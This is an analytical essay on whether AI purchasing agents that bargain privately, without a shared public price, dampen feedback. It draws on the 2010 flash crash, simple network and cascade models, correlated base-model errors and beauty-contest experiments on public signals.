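# Whether the lack of a shared public price dampens feedback among AI agents

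## The flash-crash comparison and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and acts for a person or a firm. It searches, asks for quotes, bargains and pays. As firms hand this work to agents, more transactions will have an agent on each side. People have long worried that automated trading programs can, by reacting to one another, turn a small disturbance into a large one before any person steps in. The usual example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The same worry applies to AI agents, and *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) extends the comparison to "millions or billions of agents", well beyond finance.

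Trading programs on an exchange, however, have a shared public price, which all participants see at about the same time and which their own trades move. Agents buying packaging or booking freight mostly lack one, so one might expect their errors to feed on each other less. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the role the shared price played in the 2010 flash crash.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

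The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analyzed the transaction records of all 15,000-plus accounts in the market where the crash began.

That market was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall. The E-mini traded only on Globex, an electronic platform owned by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Globex showed everyone the price and size of every trade in real time, along with the buy and sell orders waiting up to ten price steps from the last trade, but hid the traders' identities.

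The day had started with alarming news about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale, when the company mixed manual trading with several algorithms, had taken more than five hours.

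High-frequency firms, which trade in huge volume but hold very little at any moment, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They could not have absorbed the order, because Kirilenko and colleagues show that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net over the four days studied. They also found that the high-frequency firms' trading pattern did not significantly change as prices fell, so the crash did not require a malfunction. The sell program was tied to volume, so it sold faster as volume rose, and the E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes.

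The fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices for much the same thing. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY fell about 3% as well. The arbitrageurs could act on the gap between two public prices without knowing that the mutual fund company existed.

By 2:45:13 outside buyers were so scarce that the high-frequency firms were mostly trading with each other. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, to its low of 1,056. Waiting buy orders came to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

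At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which is six index points for this contract. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices steadied and soon began to climb. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so roughly half of the order was sold while prices were rising. Because the same program, following the same rule, helped drive the price down but did not prevent the recovery, the size of the order can't be the whole explanation, and other traders' reactions must also have mattered.

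The worst disruption to individual shares came later. At about 2:45, automated systems paused at many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, because prices had moved past preset thresholds. Staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Several told regulators that, with prices falling across so many kinds of securities, they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number stopped trading altogether. That left almost no buyers for sell orders, including small investors' stop-loss orders, which go off automatically when a price falls far enough. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled those trades.

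The public price spread the disturbance to people who had never dealt with the seller. It set off the automatic pauses and served as misleading evidence that something terrible had happened in the world. But every E-mini trade ran through one platform, so a single five-second halt reached every trader in the contract. Shares traded in many places, the market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, and share prices moved most wildly. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in the "highly fragmented" share markets. The company had an interest in praising its own halt, but in June the SEC had already approved a five-minute pause, across all US markets, for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

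The sell program traded without regard to price. Marron, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), locates the feedback loop in trading volume: selling raised volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. That loop is weak on its own, since each contract sold adds only 0.09 of a contract to the next minute's target. Volume swelled only because other firms were rapidly reselling. But volume was also a public number that everyone's trades moved, so removing a shared price does little to dampen feedback if another shared number remains.

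### Moving together and feeding back

Reflexive feedback is a loop in which agents' actions change a signal and the changed signal prompts more of the same actions. This can happen even if the agents don't watch each other. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) models investors who face a cap on how much they may borrow relative to what they own. When one investor sells, the price drops and everyone else's holdings of that asset lose value. That can push a second investor over the cap and force another sale, which lowers the price again.

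Synchronization means that many agents do the same thing at the same time, whether or not they influence each other. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives an example from Britain, where demand for electricity jumps when a popular television programme ends because a large share of the audience puts the kettle on. The broadcast is a common input, meaning something that many agents receive alike but do not produce. There is no feedback, because nobody boils water in response to the neighbours doing so or to the rise in demand. The surge could still strain the grid if suppliers did not check the television schedules and prepare.

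The same paper describes a nearly opposite case. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for a book about flies. One program charged 0.9963 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. The price rose by about 27% with each daily round and reached $23,698,655.93 within weeks, without any news or crowd to drive it. Coupling is the strength with which one agent's action changes what other agents do. The kettles have none, but the two pricing programs were tightly coupled, and with weaker coupling the book would have stayed cheap.

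(The paper also gives part of the blame for the 2010 crash to a small trader who placed large orders that he meant to cancel. The regulators' summary does not mention him, and the sequence above does not depend on him.)

### A purchase between two agents

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to ask many sellers for quotes in parallel, and they list purchasing between businesses among the first markets where agents will gain ground. In an invented example, a biscuit maker needs 50,000 cartons by Friday, and its agent writes to the agents of three packaging firms. One opens at 42 cents a carton. After two rounds, it and the buyer's agent settle on 39 cents, with delivery on Thursday.

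The buyer's agent can see its own stock, its deadline, its maximum price, and three quotes. The seller's agent can see its own costs and spare capacity and whatever the buyer chooses to tell it, but not the rival quotes or the buyer's maximum price. A second biscuit maker buying the same cartons that afternoon sees none of this, because the 39-cent price is not published anywhere. This is bilateral dealing, which means negotiation or trade between two parties on terms that outsiders do not see.

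*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) states that "Agentic markets are bilateral by default". It also describes a simpler arrangement, the x402 protocol, in which a server sets a price and the client pays or declines. Posted prices like these are a borderline case. If the seller shows every buyer the same price, the buyers have a signal in common, but the price is a shared public price in the full sense only if their purchases move it.

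Suppose the biscuit maker's agent misreads a stock file and pays 60 cents for immediate delivery. On an exchange, every trader would immediately see 60 cents as the latest price. Here, the biscuit maker loses about 10,000 dollars, the packaging firm gains it, and nobody else has a reason to react.

### The argument for damping

That is the intuition, and it gets stronger when one sets it against the details of 2010.

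Most of the traders who reacted that afternoon had no dealings with the mutual fund company. They reacted because they were all watching the same numbers. An error in the carton trade can spread only from one deal to the next. The overpaid packaging firm might quote a higher price to its next customer, who might accept it or might go to another supplier whose prices have not changed, so the error can stop at any step. The fire-sale loop also needs a price that applies to everyone's holdings. Cartons in a warehouse have no such price, so one bad deal does not change the value of anyone else's stock.

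Differences in timing also dampen feedback. In the E-mini, high-frequency firms tried to sell within the same four minutes to the same shrinking set of buy orders. Agents that buy for separate firms act when their firm's inventories run low or its contracts end, so their reactions are spread over days, and one firm's overreaction may coincide with slack demand from another.

Finally, errors stay local even when a firm panics. A packaging firm that switches off its agent lets down its own customers, whereas in a flash crash strangers see hundreds of securities fall at once and have to guess why. In the terms above, coupling between agents is weak, so each round of reaction should be smaller than the last (a loop gain below 1).

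This is a good argument about feedback, but a shared public price would also help people and agents catch errors. The agent that paid 60 cents had no public figure to check its offer against, and neither did its owner, so an error that stays local may also go uncorrected. If many such deals went wrong together, nobody could halt them the way the exchange halted trading in the E-mini.

The more serious problem is that agents can move in the same direction without reacting to each other's deals, and private bargaining does nothing to prevent that.

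### News, base models and platforms

If a trade newspaper reports a fire at a paper mill, every carton-buying agent that reads it may bring its orders forward the same morning. This rush is synchronization caused by a common input, the news report. It becomes feedback only if the newspaper then reports the rush itself ("carton shortage worsens") and the agents read that report too. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that language-model traders in simulated financial markets lost their stabilizing effect once they worked from a shared information environment. This finding supports the worry about shared news, but it doesn't transfer directly from financial markets to cartons.

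Shared habits are harder to spot than shared news. As Shahidi and colleagues note, some companies that sell agents train their own models, while others customize someone else's. Two biscuit makers with different vendors may therefore depend on the same base model (the underlying trained language model). If that model tends to treat a vague delivery date as a reason to pay for faster delivery, both firms will overpay in the same circumstances, without either knowing of the other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of this kind of convergence without collaboration. It also claims that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. The kettles are a counterexample, but the warning about agents does not depend on that claim.

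*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) formalizes this point using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For a fleet of agents on one model, expected shortfall has a floor that remains however large the fleet grows. Independent mistakes average out across a thousand private deals, but a mistake that all thousand buyers share does not. The paper rightly treats agents' responses to each other as additional channels, on top of the shared model, because the argument for damping applies to those responses and does not lower the floor.

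Platforms can do damage through a common input or through a feedback loop. Agents that bargain in private may still depend on the same model provider, marketplace or payment service, and an outage there stops them all together. Such an outage is a common input, much like the end of the broadcast. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites over-reliance on a small number of US technology firms as a major vulnerability. A platform can also create a feedback loop. Shahidi and colleagues list congestion among the frictions that agents may bring to markets. Suppose heavy traffic slows a marketplace, and agents that get no answer in time resend their requests. The repeats slow it further, and more agents run out of time. Each agent still deals privately with one seller, but they now share a waiting time that their own requests lengthen.

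## What theory says about one price, pairwise dealings and common inputs

The argument for damping depends on dealing in pairs weakening the coupling between agents. A model small enough to work out by hand can test that assumption, though it is only an illustration and its round numbers do not describe a real market.

### The same total with or without a shared price

In a hypothetical market, 100 agents buy from and sell to one another. Each agent sees how far other agents' prices are above or below normal, on average, among the prices visible to it. In the next round, its own prices deviate from normal by a fraction g of that average. At g = 0.8, an agent that sees prices 10 cents above normal on average sets its own 8 cents above normal.

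With a shared public price, every agent sees the average of all 100. If that average is 1 cent too high in this round, everyone is 0.8 cents too high in the next round, then 0.64 cents, and so on. The loop gain is 0.8, and the rounds add up to

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

In bilateral dealing, each agent sees only its own partners' prices. Suppose g is 0.8, everyone has two partners, and one agent makes an error of 1 cent. That agent's price is one of the two each partner sees, so each partner moves by 0.4 cents, or 0.8 cents in total. With ten partners, each would move by 0.08 cents, again 0.8 cents in total. As long as all agents have the same number of partners, the total response is always g times the error. The average error across the population therefore follows the same equation as under a shared price (new average = g × old average), and a 1-cent error again adds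 up to 5 cents.

So in this model, removing the shared price does not dampen total feedback. Each error reaches fewer agents, but each of those agents gives it more weight. On an exchange with 100 equal traders, one trader's error has a weight of one hundredth in the price everyone sees, while an agent with two partners gives each partner's error a weight of one half.

Pairwise dealing does change which agents an error reaches, and when. Suppose the 100 agents form a ring, each dealing with the neighbour on either side, and one agent makes an error of 1. After one round, its two neighbours are off by 0.4 each. After two rounds, the next pair are off by 0.16 each, and the original agent is off by 0.32 because its neighbours' errors feed back to it. The error moves outward one place per round, so it takes 50 rounds to reach the far side. By then, the deviations of all 100 agents add up to 0.8⁵⁰,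 or about 0.000014, of the original error.

Over all rounds, the original agent's deviations on the ring add up to 1.67 and each neighbour's to 0.83, and the total per agent halves with every further step. The seven agents nearest to the error account for about 92% of the overall total of 5. With a shared price, each of the 99 other agents has a total deviation of 0.04. Bilateral dealing therefore shields distant agents but leaves the original agent's trading partners with larger deviations. If a firm can easily absorb 0.04 but gets into trouble at 0.8, the shared price is safer for a single error.

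The ring gives no protection when every agent starts with the same error. If all 100 agents begin 1 cent too high, each agent's partners and the population average are also 1 cent too high, so the ring and the exchange produce the same result for every agent in every round.

### Hubs

The equal totals depend on everyone having the same number of partners, which is rarely true of real trading networks. In an extreme case, one wholesaler deals with 99 shops that deal with nobody else. If the wholesaler makes an error of 1, every shop sees only that error, so all 99 move by 0.8. Over all rounds, the deviations add up to about 223. If a single shop makes an error of 1, it is only one part in 99 of what the wholesaler sees, and the deviations add up to about 2.8.

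If the initial error is equally likely to strike any of the 100 firms, the expected total is still 5, but that average now combines 99 small outcomes with one very large one. The disturbance still dies out, since each return trip through the wholesaler shrinks it to 64% of its previous size, but it can do a lot of harm first. Errors also spread faster than they did around the ring, because any error can reach every firm within two rounds. The damping argument is therefore weakest where many agents deal through the same large supplier or marketplace, even if every deal is private.

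### Weaker and slower reactions

Bilateral dealing would dampen feedback if it lowered the gain g by making agents react less strongly. The reduction is larger when g starts close to 1. Lowering g from 0.95 to 0.85 cuts the total from 20 to 6.7, whereas lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the total only from 1.43 to 1.25.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives the same multiplier for AI agents that manage people's investments and sell automatically when prices fall. The loop gain is a product that rises with the agents' share of the market, the share of their wealth under automatic selling rules, the strength of those rules, and how far a given sale moves the price. A simulation of repeated rounds of selling closely matched the formula, giving a multiplier of 5.00 at a gain of 0.80 and 19.89 at a gain of 0.95, where the formula predicts 20.

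The price-impact factor makes the damping argument precise. If one firm's purchase of cartons does not move a price that anyone else pays, the factor is zero, and so is the gain through this channel. The gain through other channels can still be positive, for example if a supplier raises its next quote.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated the gain for the E-mini, the futures contract in which the 2010 flash crash began, by fitting a Hawkes model to its price changes from 1998 to 2010. In a Hawkes model, events arrive at some background rate, and each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The "branching ratio", n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers, and it corresponds to the loop gain. Each outside event triggers, on average, n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) further events in total.

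Filimonov and Sornette put the ratio at about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onward. During the flash crash of May 2010, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By the formula, this would have raised the number of price changes per outside event from about 3.6 to 20. On 27 April 2010, after a downgrade of Greek debt, the price fall and the jump in volume were similar in size to those in the flash crash, but the ratio stayed within its normal range. They conclude that outside news drove the April fall and that feedback drove much of the May crash.

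*Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates a similar value for Bitcoin, 0.75. All these markets have a shared public price, so the estimates can't show what the gain would be without one.

The gain may be lower in bilateral dealing. A buyer's agent may treat one supplier's high quote as specific to that supplier, and contracts may fix prices for months. People may also give a public number more weight than it deserves. But an agent with only two suppliers has little other information, so if both raise their quotes, it may reasonably infer a general shortage. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

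Slower reactions are a separate benefit, although delay alone doesn't reduce the total in the linear model, which is 5 whether a round lasts a second or a week. Delay helps if the disturbance fades between rounds because someone corrects the error or a warehouse refills. If a tenth of what remains fades each day, agents that react on the same day have a gain of 0.8 and a total of 5, while agents that wait five days have a gain of 0.8 × 0.9⁵, about 0.47, and a total of about 1.9. Longer rounds also give people time to step in. At a gain of 0.8, a disturbance halves in about three rounds, which could be three seconds on an exchange and three weeks in the carton trade.

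In Kohli's analysis, the effect of delay can depend on the rule that agents follow. Kohli's algebra implies that spreading a large sale evenly over several days, instead of completing it in one, dampens feedback from rules that trigger sales when prices become volatile. This is because several small price moves add less to measured volatility than one large move. Spreading the sale out doesn't dampen feedback from rules that trigger sales after a given loss, since the price ends up just as low. The results were reversed in the full simulation, where the effect of a sale on the price fades over time. Spreading sales out worked best against the loss rules, while giving agents different settings worked best against the volatility rules.

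### When one failure is enough

All agents in the linear model react in proportion to what they see. Many decisions are more abrupt, such as whether to drop a supplier or stop trading. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies agents that do nothing until a certain fraction of their neighbours have switched, and then switch too. An agent's neighbours are the other agents whose behaviour it watches, and switching can stand for failing.

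If an agent's threshold is 18%, it reacts once 18% of its partners have failed. An agent with three partners reacts to a single failure, because that is 33% of its partners. For an agent with 1,000 partners, one failure is only 0.1%, and it won't react until 180 have failed. In general, a single failure can trigger an agent with k partners only if its threshold is no higher than 1/k, which at 18% means five partners or fewer. Here, having few partners makes agents more fragile, although their narrow view was supposed to dampen feedback.

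One fragile agent is harmless if all its partners are robust. For a small failure to spread widely, the agents that one failure can tip must form a connected cluster across the network. Watts's condition for this amounts to a loop gain above 1. The gain is the average number of other links held by an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link, where agents that one failure cannot tip count as zero. When the gain exceeds 1, a single failure has some chance of setting off a huge cascade. As the cluster fails, more robust agents end up with several failed partners at once, and they fail too.

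Adding partners can therefore either enable or prevent large cascades. In a random network where all thresholds are 18%, large cascades are possible when agents have between roughly one and six partners on average. With fewer, the network splits into disconnected pieces, so a failure cannot spread far. With more, most agents have too many partners for one failure to reach their threshold. A market with bilateral dealing could fall below, within or above this range.

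Near the upper end of the range, a long calm period is weak evidence that a system is safe. Watts simulated 1,000 agents with about six partners each and started with one failure at a time. In 999 of 1,000 trials the failure hardly spread, and in the remaining trial it spread through the whole system. Nothing would have distinguished that failure from the others beforehand. A bilateral market could therefore go years without a large cascade and still be vulnerable to one.

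Hubs play a different role here than in the linear model. A firm with hundreds of partners is hard to tip, so networks in which some firms have far more partners than others tend to withstand random failures better. But if a hub does fail, any of its many partners may belong to the fragile cluster. When that cluster is small, the chance of a large cascade rises roughly in proportion to the number of partners the first failing firm has. Differences between the agents' thresholds make the network less stable, because they leave some agents very easy to tip.

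A public signal makes threshold agents ignore small shocks and respond together to large ones. If 1,000 agents with 18% thresholds all watch the same tally of failures, none of them switches until the tally reaches 180, and then all the rest do. If a faulty update disables a fifth of them at once, all the others switch in the next round. If each agent instead saw only three partners, chosen at random, about half of the others would see at least one failure and switch in that round, and many of the rest would probably follow. Dealing in pairs delays this collapse but may well not prevent it.

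Diseases behave in the opposite way, since every contact is a separate chance of infection and more contacts help the disease spread. The 2014 review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* gives the same critical value for diseases and threshold behaviour, 1 divided by the average number of contacts. A disease spreads widely when its transmission rate is above that value, and threshold behaviour spreads widely when the threshold is below it.

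Whether fewer partners dampen feedback depends on how agents react. Fewer partners reduce contagion if every deal carries a fixed chance of passing trouble on, and they leave the total unchanged if agents respond in proportion to an average. If agents respond to the fraction of partners in trouble, fewer partners can make contagion worse. The damping argument implicitly relies on a fixed chance per deal. That seems reasonable for an overpayment that a supplier may or may not carry into its next quote, but less so for an agent instructed to change suppliers as soon as deliveries look unreliable.

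### Bargaining without a central price

Watts's agents never switch back, so his model cannot show whether a bilateral market settles down again. *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks* (Lock, Evans and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question with agents that bargain. One of its examples is a coffee trade in which farms sell to roasters, shops and supermarkets, and nobody publishes a price.

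For each possible trade, the buyer and the seller each keep a standing offer. The procedure repeatedly picks a random agent from those that may want to change an offer. That agent treats its partners' current offers as prices and works out which set of trades would benefit it most. It matches its partners' offers on those trades. On the others, it offers one step less than the seller is asking if it is the buyer, or asks one step more than the buyer is offering if it is the seller. Bargaining ends when no agent wants to change an offer, and the trades with matching offers then go ahead.

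Lock and colleagues prove that this process reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 if the trading network has no loops. They prove the same for somewhat denser networks if the agents treat goods as substitutes, as a biscuit maker would treat cartons from two suppliers. For even denser networks, they offer a conjecture and simulations in which prices always settled.

They also give an example in which bargaining never ends. A seller can supply one item at a cost of 6, another at 7, or both for 9. The buyer wants only one of them. At prices of 5 each, the seller is willing to supply both but neither one alone, so the buyer turns one down, the seller withdraws, and after two moves each they are back where they started. The loop arises because the seller would rather supply the goods together, and it requires no public signal or third party.

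Shocks also spread through the simulated markets. After prices had settled in a network of buyers and sellers, Lock and colleagues changed how much some agents valued the good. When they changed the valuations of 25% of the agents, roughly half or more of all agents had to revise their offers. Prices then settled again, considerably faster than the first time.

A price can therefore spread through a chain of private deals, so an error in one pair can reach others even without a public price. The same chain can also help correct the error, since an agent about to pay 60 cents for a carton may hold another supplier's offer of 42. However, the agents in this model have fixed private values, so they never want something more because others are paying more for it. The results are good evidence that ordinary bargaining can settle without a central price, but they aren't evidence about panics, which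 the model rules out by assumption.

### What many agents have in common

A short formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that N agents act, that each one's action varies with variance σ² (a measure of how far it strays from its mean), and that ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average action is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As the number of agents grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second remains as a floor. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies this formula to the part of each trader's action that doesn't push the price toward its true value, and measures a floor of about half the variance of a single model. Agreement isn't harmful in itself, since adding more models in that study brought the price closer to the true value when they read the situation correctly.

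The same formula gives an effective number of independent agents, meaning the number of unrelated agents whose average would vary just as much:

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 agents with no correlation, the effective number is 1,000. At ρ = 0.04, a correlation that would be hard to notice in any two agents, it drops to about 24. At ρ = 0.41 it is about 2.4. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to forecasts by language-model agents. The formula does not depend on who sees whose prices. If a thousand carton buyers bargain privately and their errors have a correlation of 0.41, they overspend and underspend almost as if there were only two or three of them.

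Using several model providers helps only to a limited extent. Kohli calculates an effective number of 2.0 for investment agents when one provider has about 80% of the users. Spreading the users over an unlimited number of equally small providers would raise it only to 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree. These figures assume that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the individual client. The effective number is higher if agents respond more to their own client's circumstances.

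### From synchronization to feedback

All of this is synchronization. It becomes feedback only if the result returns to the agents as an input, for example when they consult a database of recent deals that now contains their own inflated prices.

The two combine in the linear model, where the average action in each round is g times the previous average plus the average of the agents' new errors. If new errors are independent from one round to the next and their average has variance V, the variance of the average action settles at V/(1 − g²). If every agent has the same number of partners, the result is the same for a shared price and for bilateral dealing. *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) uses the same general idea to explain why prices swing more than news about the underlying assets seems to justify.

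The table shows how much the average action of 1,000 agents typically varies (its standard deviation), as a share of a single agent's typical error.

| Correlation between agents' errors | Effective number of agents | Swing with no feedback | Swing at g = 0.8 | Swing at g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 2.05 |

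Even if bilateral dealing eliminated feedback completely, agents with a correlation of 0.41 would still swing by 0.64, almost twice as much as agents with a correlation of 0.04 and a gain of 0.8. The less correlated agents would swing about as much only at a gain of 0.95, the peak estimate for the flash crash. Feedback multiplies the error that agents share. It does little when errors are independent, because a thousand independent errors nearly cancel and leave little to amplify.

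A trained habit can do more harm than the table suggests, because it affects prices again in every round. If a shared base model leads every agent to pay 2 cents too much, and the agents also follow 80% of the average deviation they see, prices settle at 10 cents above normal (2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10). Without feedback, they would stay 2 cents above normal.

In Kohli's simulated stock market, synchronization seems to have mattered more than feedback. Automatic selling rules deepened market-wide declines, while greater agreement between the models' views mostly moved money from one share to another. Kohli attributes the role of automation to propagation, which would depend on loop gain. But even with selling rules on every account and the agents holding up to a fifth of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to enlarge a shock by about 6%. Kohli's index of fragility also produced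 forecasts that were no worse without the gain. Much of the damage probably came from many accounts reacting at once to the same fall in prices or rise in volatility.

The two are hard to tell apart in real data. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) points out that a burst of events can come from stronger triggering or from more outside events, and that the total level of activity is not enough to tell which. A changing rate of outside events can make feedback look much stronger than it is. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), a mixture of random processes with no feedback produced an estimated branching ratio close to 1.

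This weakens the estimates for the E-mini, though it is unclear by how much. Filimonov and Sornette tried to limit the problem by using windows of 10 to 30 minutes, and they argue that such short windows make their figures too low. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) finds that a ratio of exactly 1 fits S&P futures best, but cautions that this holds only if Hawkes processes represent markets exactly. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) describes the debate as still open. The same method produced a rise during the flash crash and a flat reading on 27 April, so the contrast between them is more convincing than any single value.

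An experimenter can separate herding from convergence that would happen anyway by cutting the agents off from one another and checking whether they still move together. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with trading agents in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. Groups of isolated agents also converged on the same stocks, so only convergence beyond that level can count as herding.

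## Experiments that give or withhold a public signal

An experimenter can change what all the agents see without cutting them off from one another. Economists have done this with simple games in which players receive some information privately and some publicly. Many of these games build on a model from Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002).

### Wanting to be right and wanting to match

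Suppose each agent has to estimate something uncertain, such as next month's demand for cartons. It loses points for missing the true value and for differing from the other agents' answers. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1, and the weight on being right is 1 − r. Morris and Shin compare this to a beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, in which people win by picking the faces that most other entrants pick.

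Each agent sees a public signal and a private signal. Everyone sees the same public signal and knows that everyone else sees it, while the private signal differs from agent to agent. Each signal equals the true value plus a random error. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α, and each private signal has precision β.

At r = 0, an agent only wants the best estimate, so it weights the signals by their precision. If they are equally precise, each gets a weight of 0.50. At r = 0.8, matching matters more than accuracy, and the public signal is the better guide to what others will answer because they have all seen it. If the others give it a weight of 0.50, an agent's best response is a weight of 0.70. If the others have worked that out too, the best response is 0.78, then about 0.81, and so on. Each step is 0.4 times the previous one,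 and the process settles at the point where no agent wants to change its weight. That equilibrium weight on the public signal is

α/[α + β(1 − r)].

For equally precise signals, this gives a weight of 0.50 at r = 0, 0.67 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.8. Morris and Shin call the extra weight overreaction, but each agent is doing the best it can, given what the others do.

The extra weight makes the agents' errors more alike, because everyone shares the error in the public signal. When the public and private signals are equally precise, the formula implies that any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.50 at r = 0, 0.80 at r = 0.5 and 0.96 at r = 0.8. Without the public signal, the correlation would be zero. The agents synchronize entirely through this common input. There is no reflexive feedback, because their answers never change the signal.

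The benefit of withholding a public signal therefore depends on r. A biscuit maker gains nothing by paying the same price as other biscuit makers, so its r is close to zero in ordinary weeks. But when cartons may run out, it needs to order early if its rivals do. A public report of a shortage then gives it news about supply and also helps it predict what its rivals will do. Investors who fear a run on a fund are in a similar position.

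### When a public signal does harm

In the model, points gained by matching come at other agents' expense, so Morris and Shin judge the overall result only by how close the answers are to the truth. By that standard, a poor public signal can be worse than none. Suppose r is 0.8, the private signals have a precision of 1, and the public signal has a precision of 0.3. The agents would be most accurate if they gave the public signal a weight of 0.23, but in equilibrium they give it 0.60. This makes their average squared error 1.36, compared with 1.00 if they had only their private signals and 0.77 if they weighted both signals by precision.

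Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours transparency. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, explain his point that a public signal can be worse than no signal only if it is less precise than the private ones. In the model, the ratio of public to private precision, α/β, has to be below 2r − 1. That threshold is 0.6 at r = 0.8, and when r is 0.5 or less, having a public signal is never worse than having none. Making an existing public signal slightly more precise does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as the private signals. Central banks' forecasts, the usual example of public information in this debate, seem to be better than private ones.

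Morris, Shin and Hui Tong replied in 2006 that the harm can occur even with a more precise public signal if the private signals are correlated with each other. This matters for AI agents because a shared base model can make their readings of private information less independent than they look.

Svensson's reply is convincing for central banks, which employ many economists to get their forecasts right. It is less convincing for a little-used marketplace, where the latest price may reflect a single careless purchase. Such a price could easily be less precise than what each buyer already knows about its own suppliers.

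### How much weight people give it

Cornand and Heinemann tested the model in an experiment published in 2014. In each round, the computer paired participants at random and gave each person two equally precise signals about an unknown number, one private and one common to both players. When only accuracy counted, participants gave the signals equal weight. As matching the other player became more important, they shifted toward the common signal, but by significantly less than the equilibrium formula predicts.

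The behaviour of Cornand and Heinemann's participants fits a model in which people reason only a step or two ahead. At r = 0.8, successive best responses gave the common signal a weight of 0.50, 0.70, 0.78 and so on, up to 0.83. Participants gave it a weight at or below the second number in such sequences. They realized that the other player would also see the common signal, but did not account for the other player realizing the same about them. Even when only matching counted, they gave some weight to their private signals, which kept them from coordinating fully.

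In the 2015 paper, Cornand and Heinemann show that if agents stop at the second step of reasoning, a more precise public signal always brings their answers closer to the truth. If they reason to the third step or beyond, it can do harm when r is above 0.6 and the private signals are much more precise than the public one.

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, also varied the quality of the public signal. Their 108 participants, mostly students in Lyon, played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, participants estimated an unknown number and gave a separate answer that had to be close to both that number and the rest of the group's answers. Private signals were off by up to 10 in either direction, and the public signal by up to 5, 10 or 20, depending on the stage of the experiment. The table shows the average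 weight on the public signal, with the theoretical value in brackets.

| Largest error in the public signal | Plain estimate | Answer at r = 0.5 | Answer at r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 20 | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.17) | 0.61 (0.41) |

The wish to match others pulled people toward the public signal, since the weights rise from left to right in every row. But people also misjudged how good the signals were, giving too little weight to a precise public signal and far too much to an imprecise one, even in the plain estimate, where they had no reason to match anybody. Most of their weights were closer to one half than the theory predicts. This may partly reflect the design, which only let participants choose a value between their two signals.

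The bottom row is the most relevant to the damping argument. People gave a bad public number much more weight than its accuracy justified, so withholding it would have made their answers less alike and more accurate. Withholding the precise signal in the top row would have made answers less accurate, because people would have lost their best source of information.

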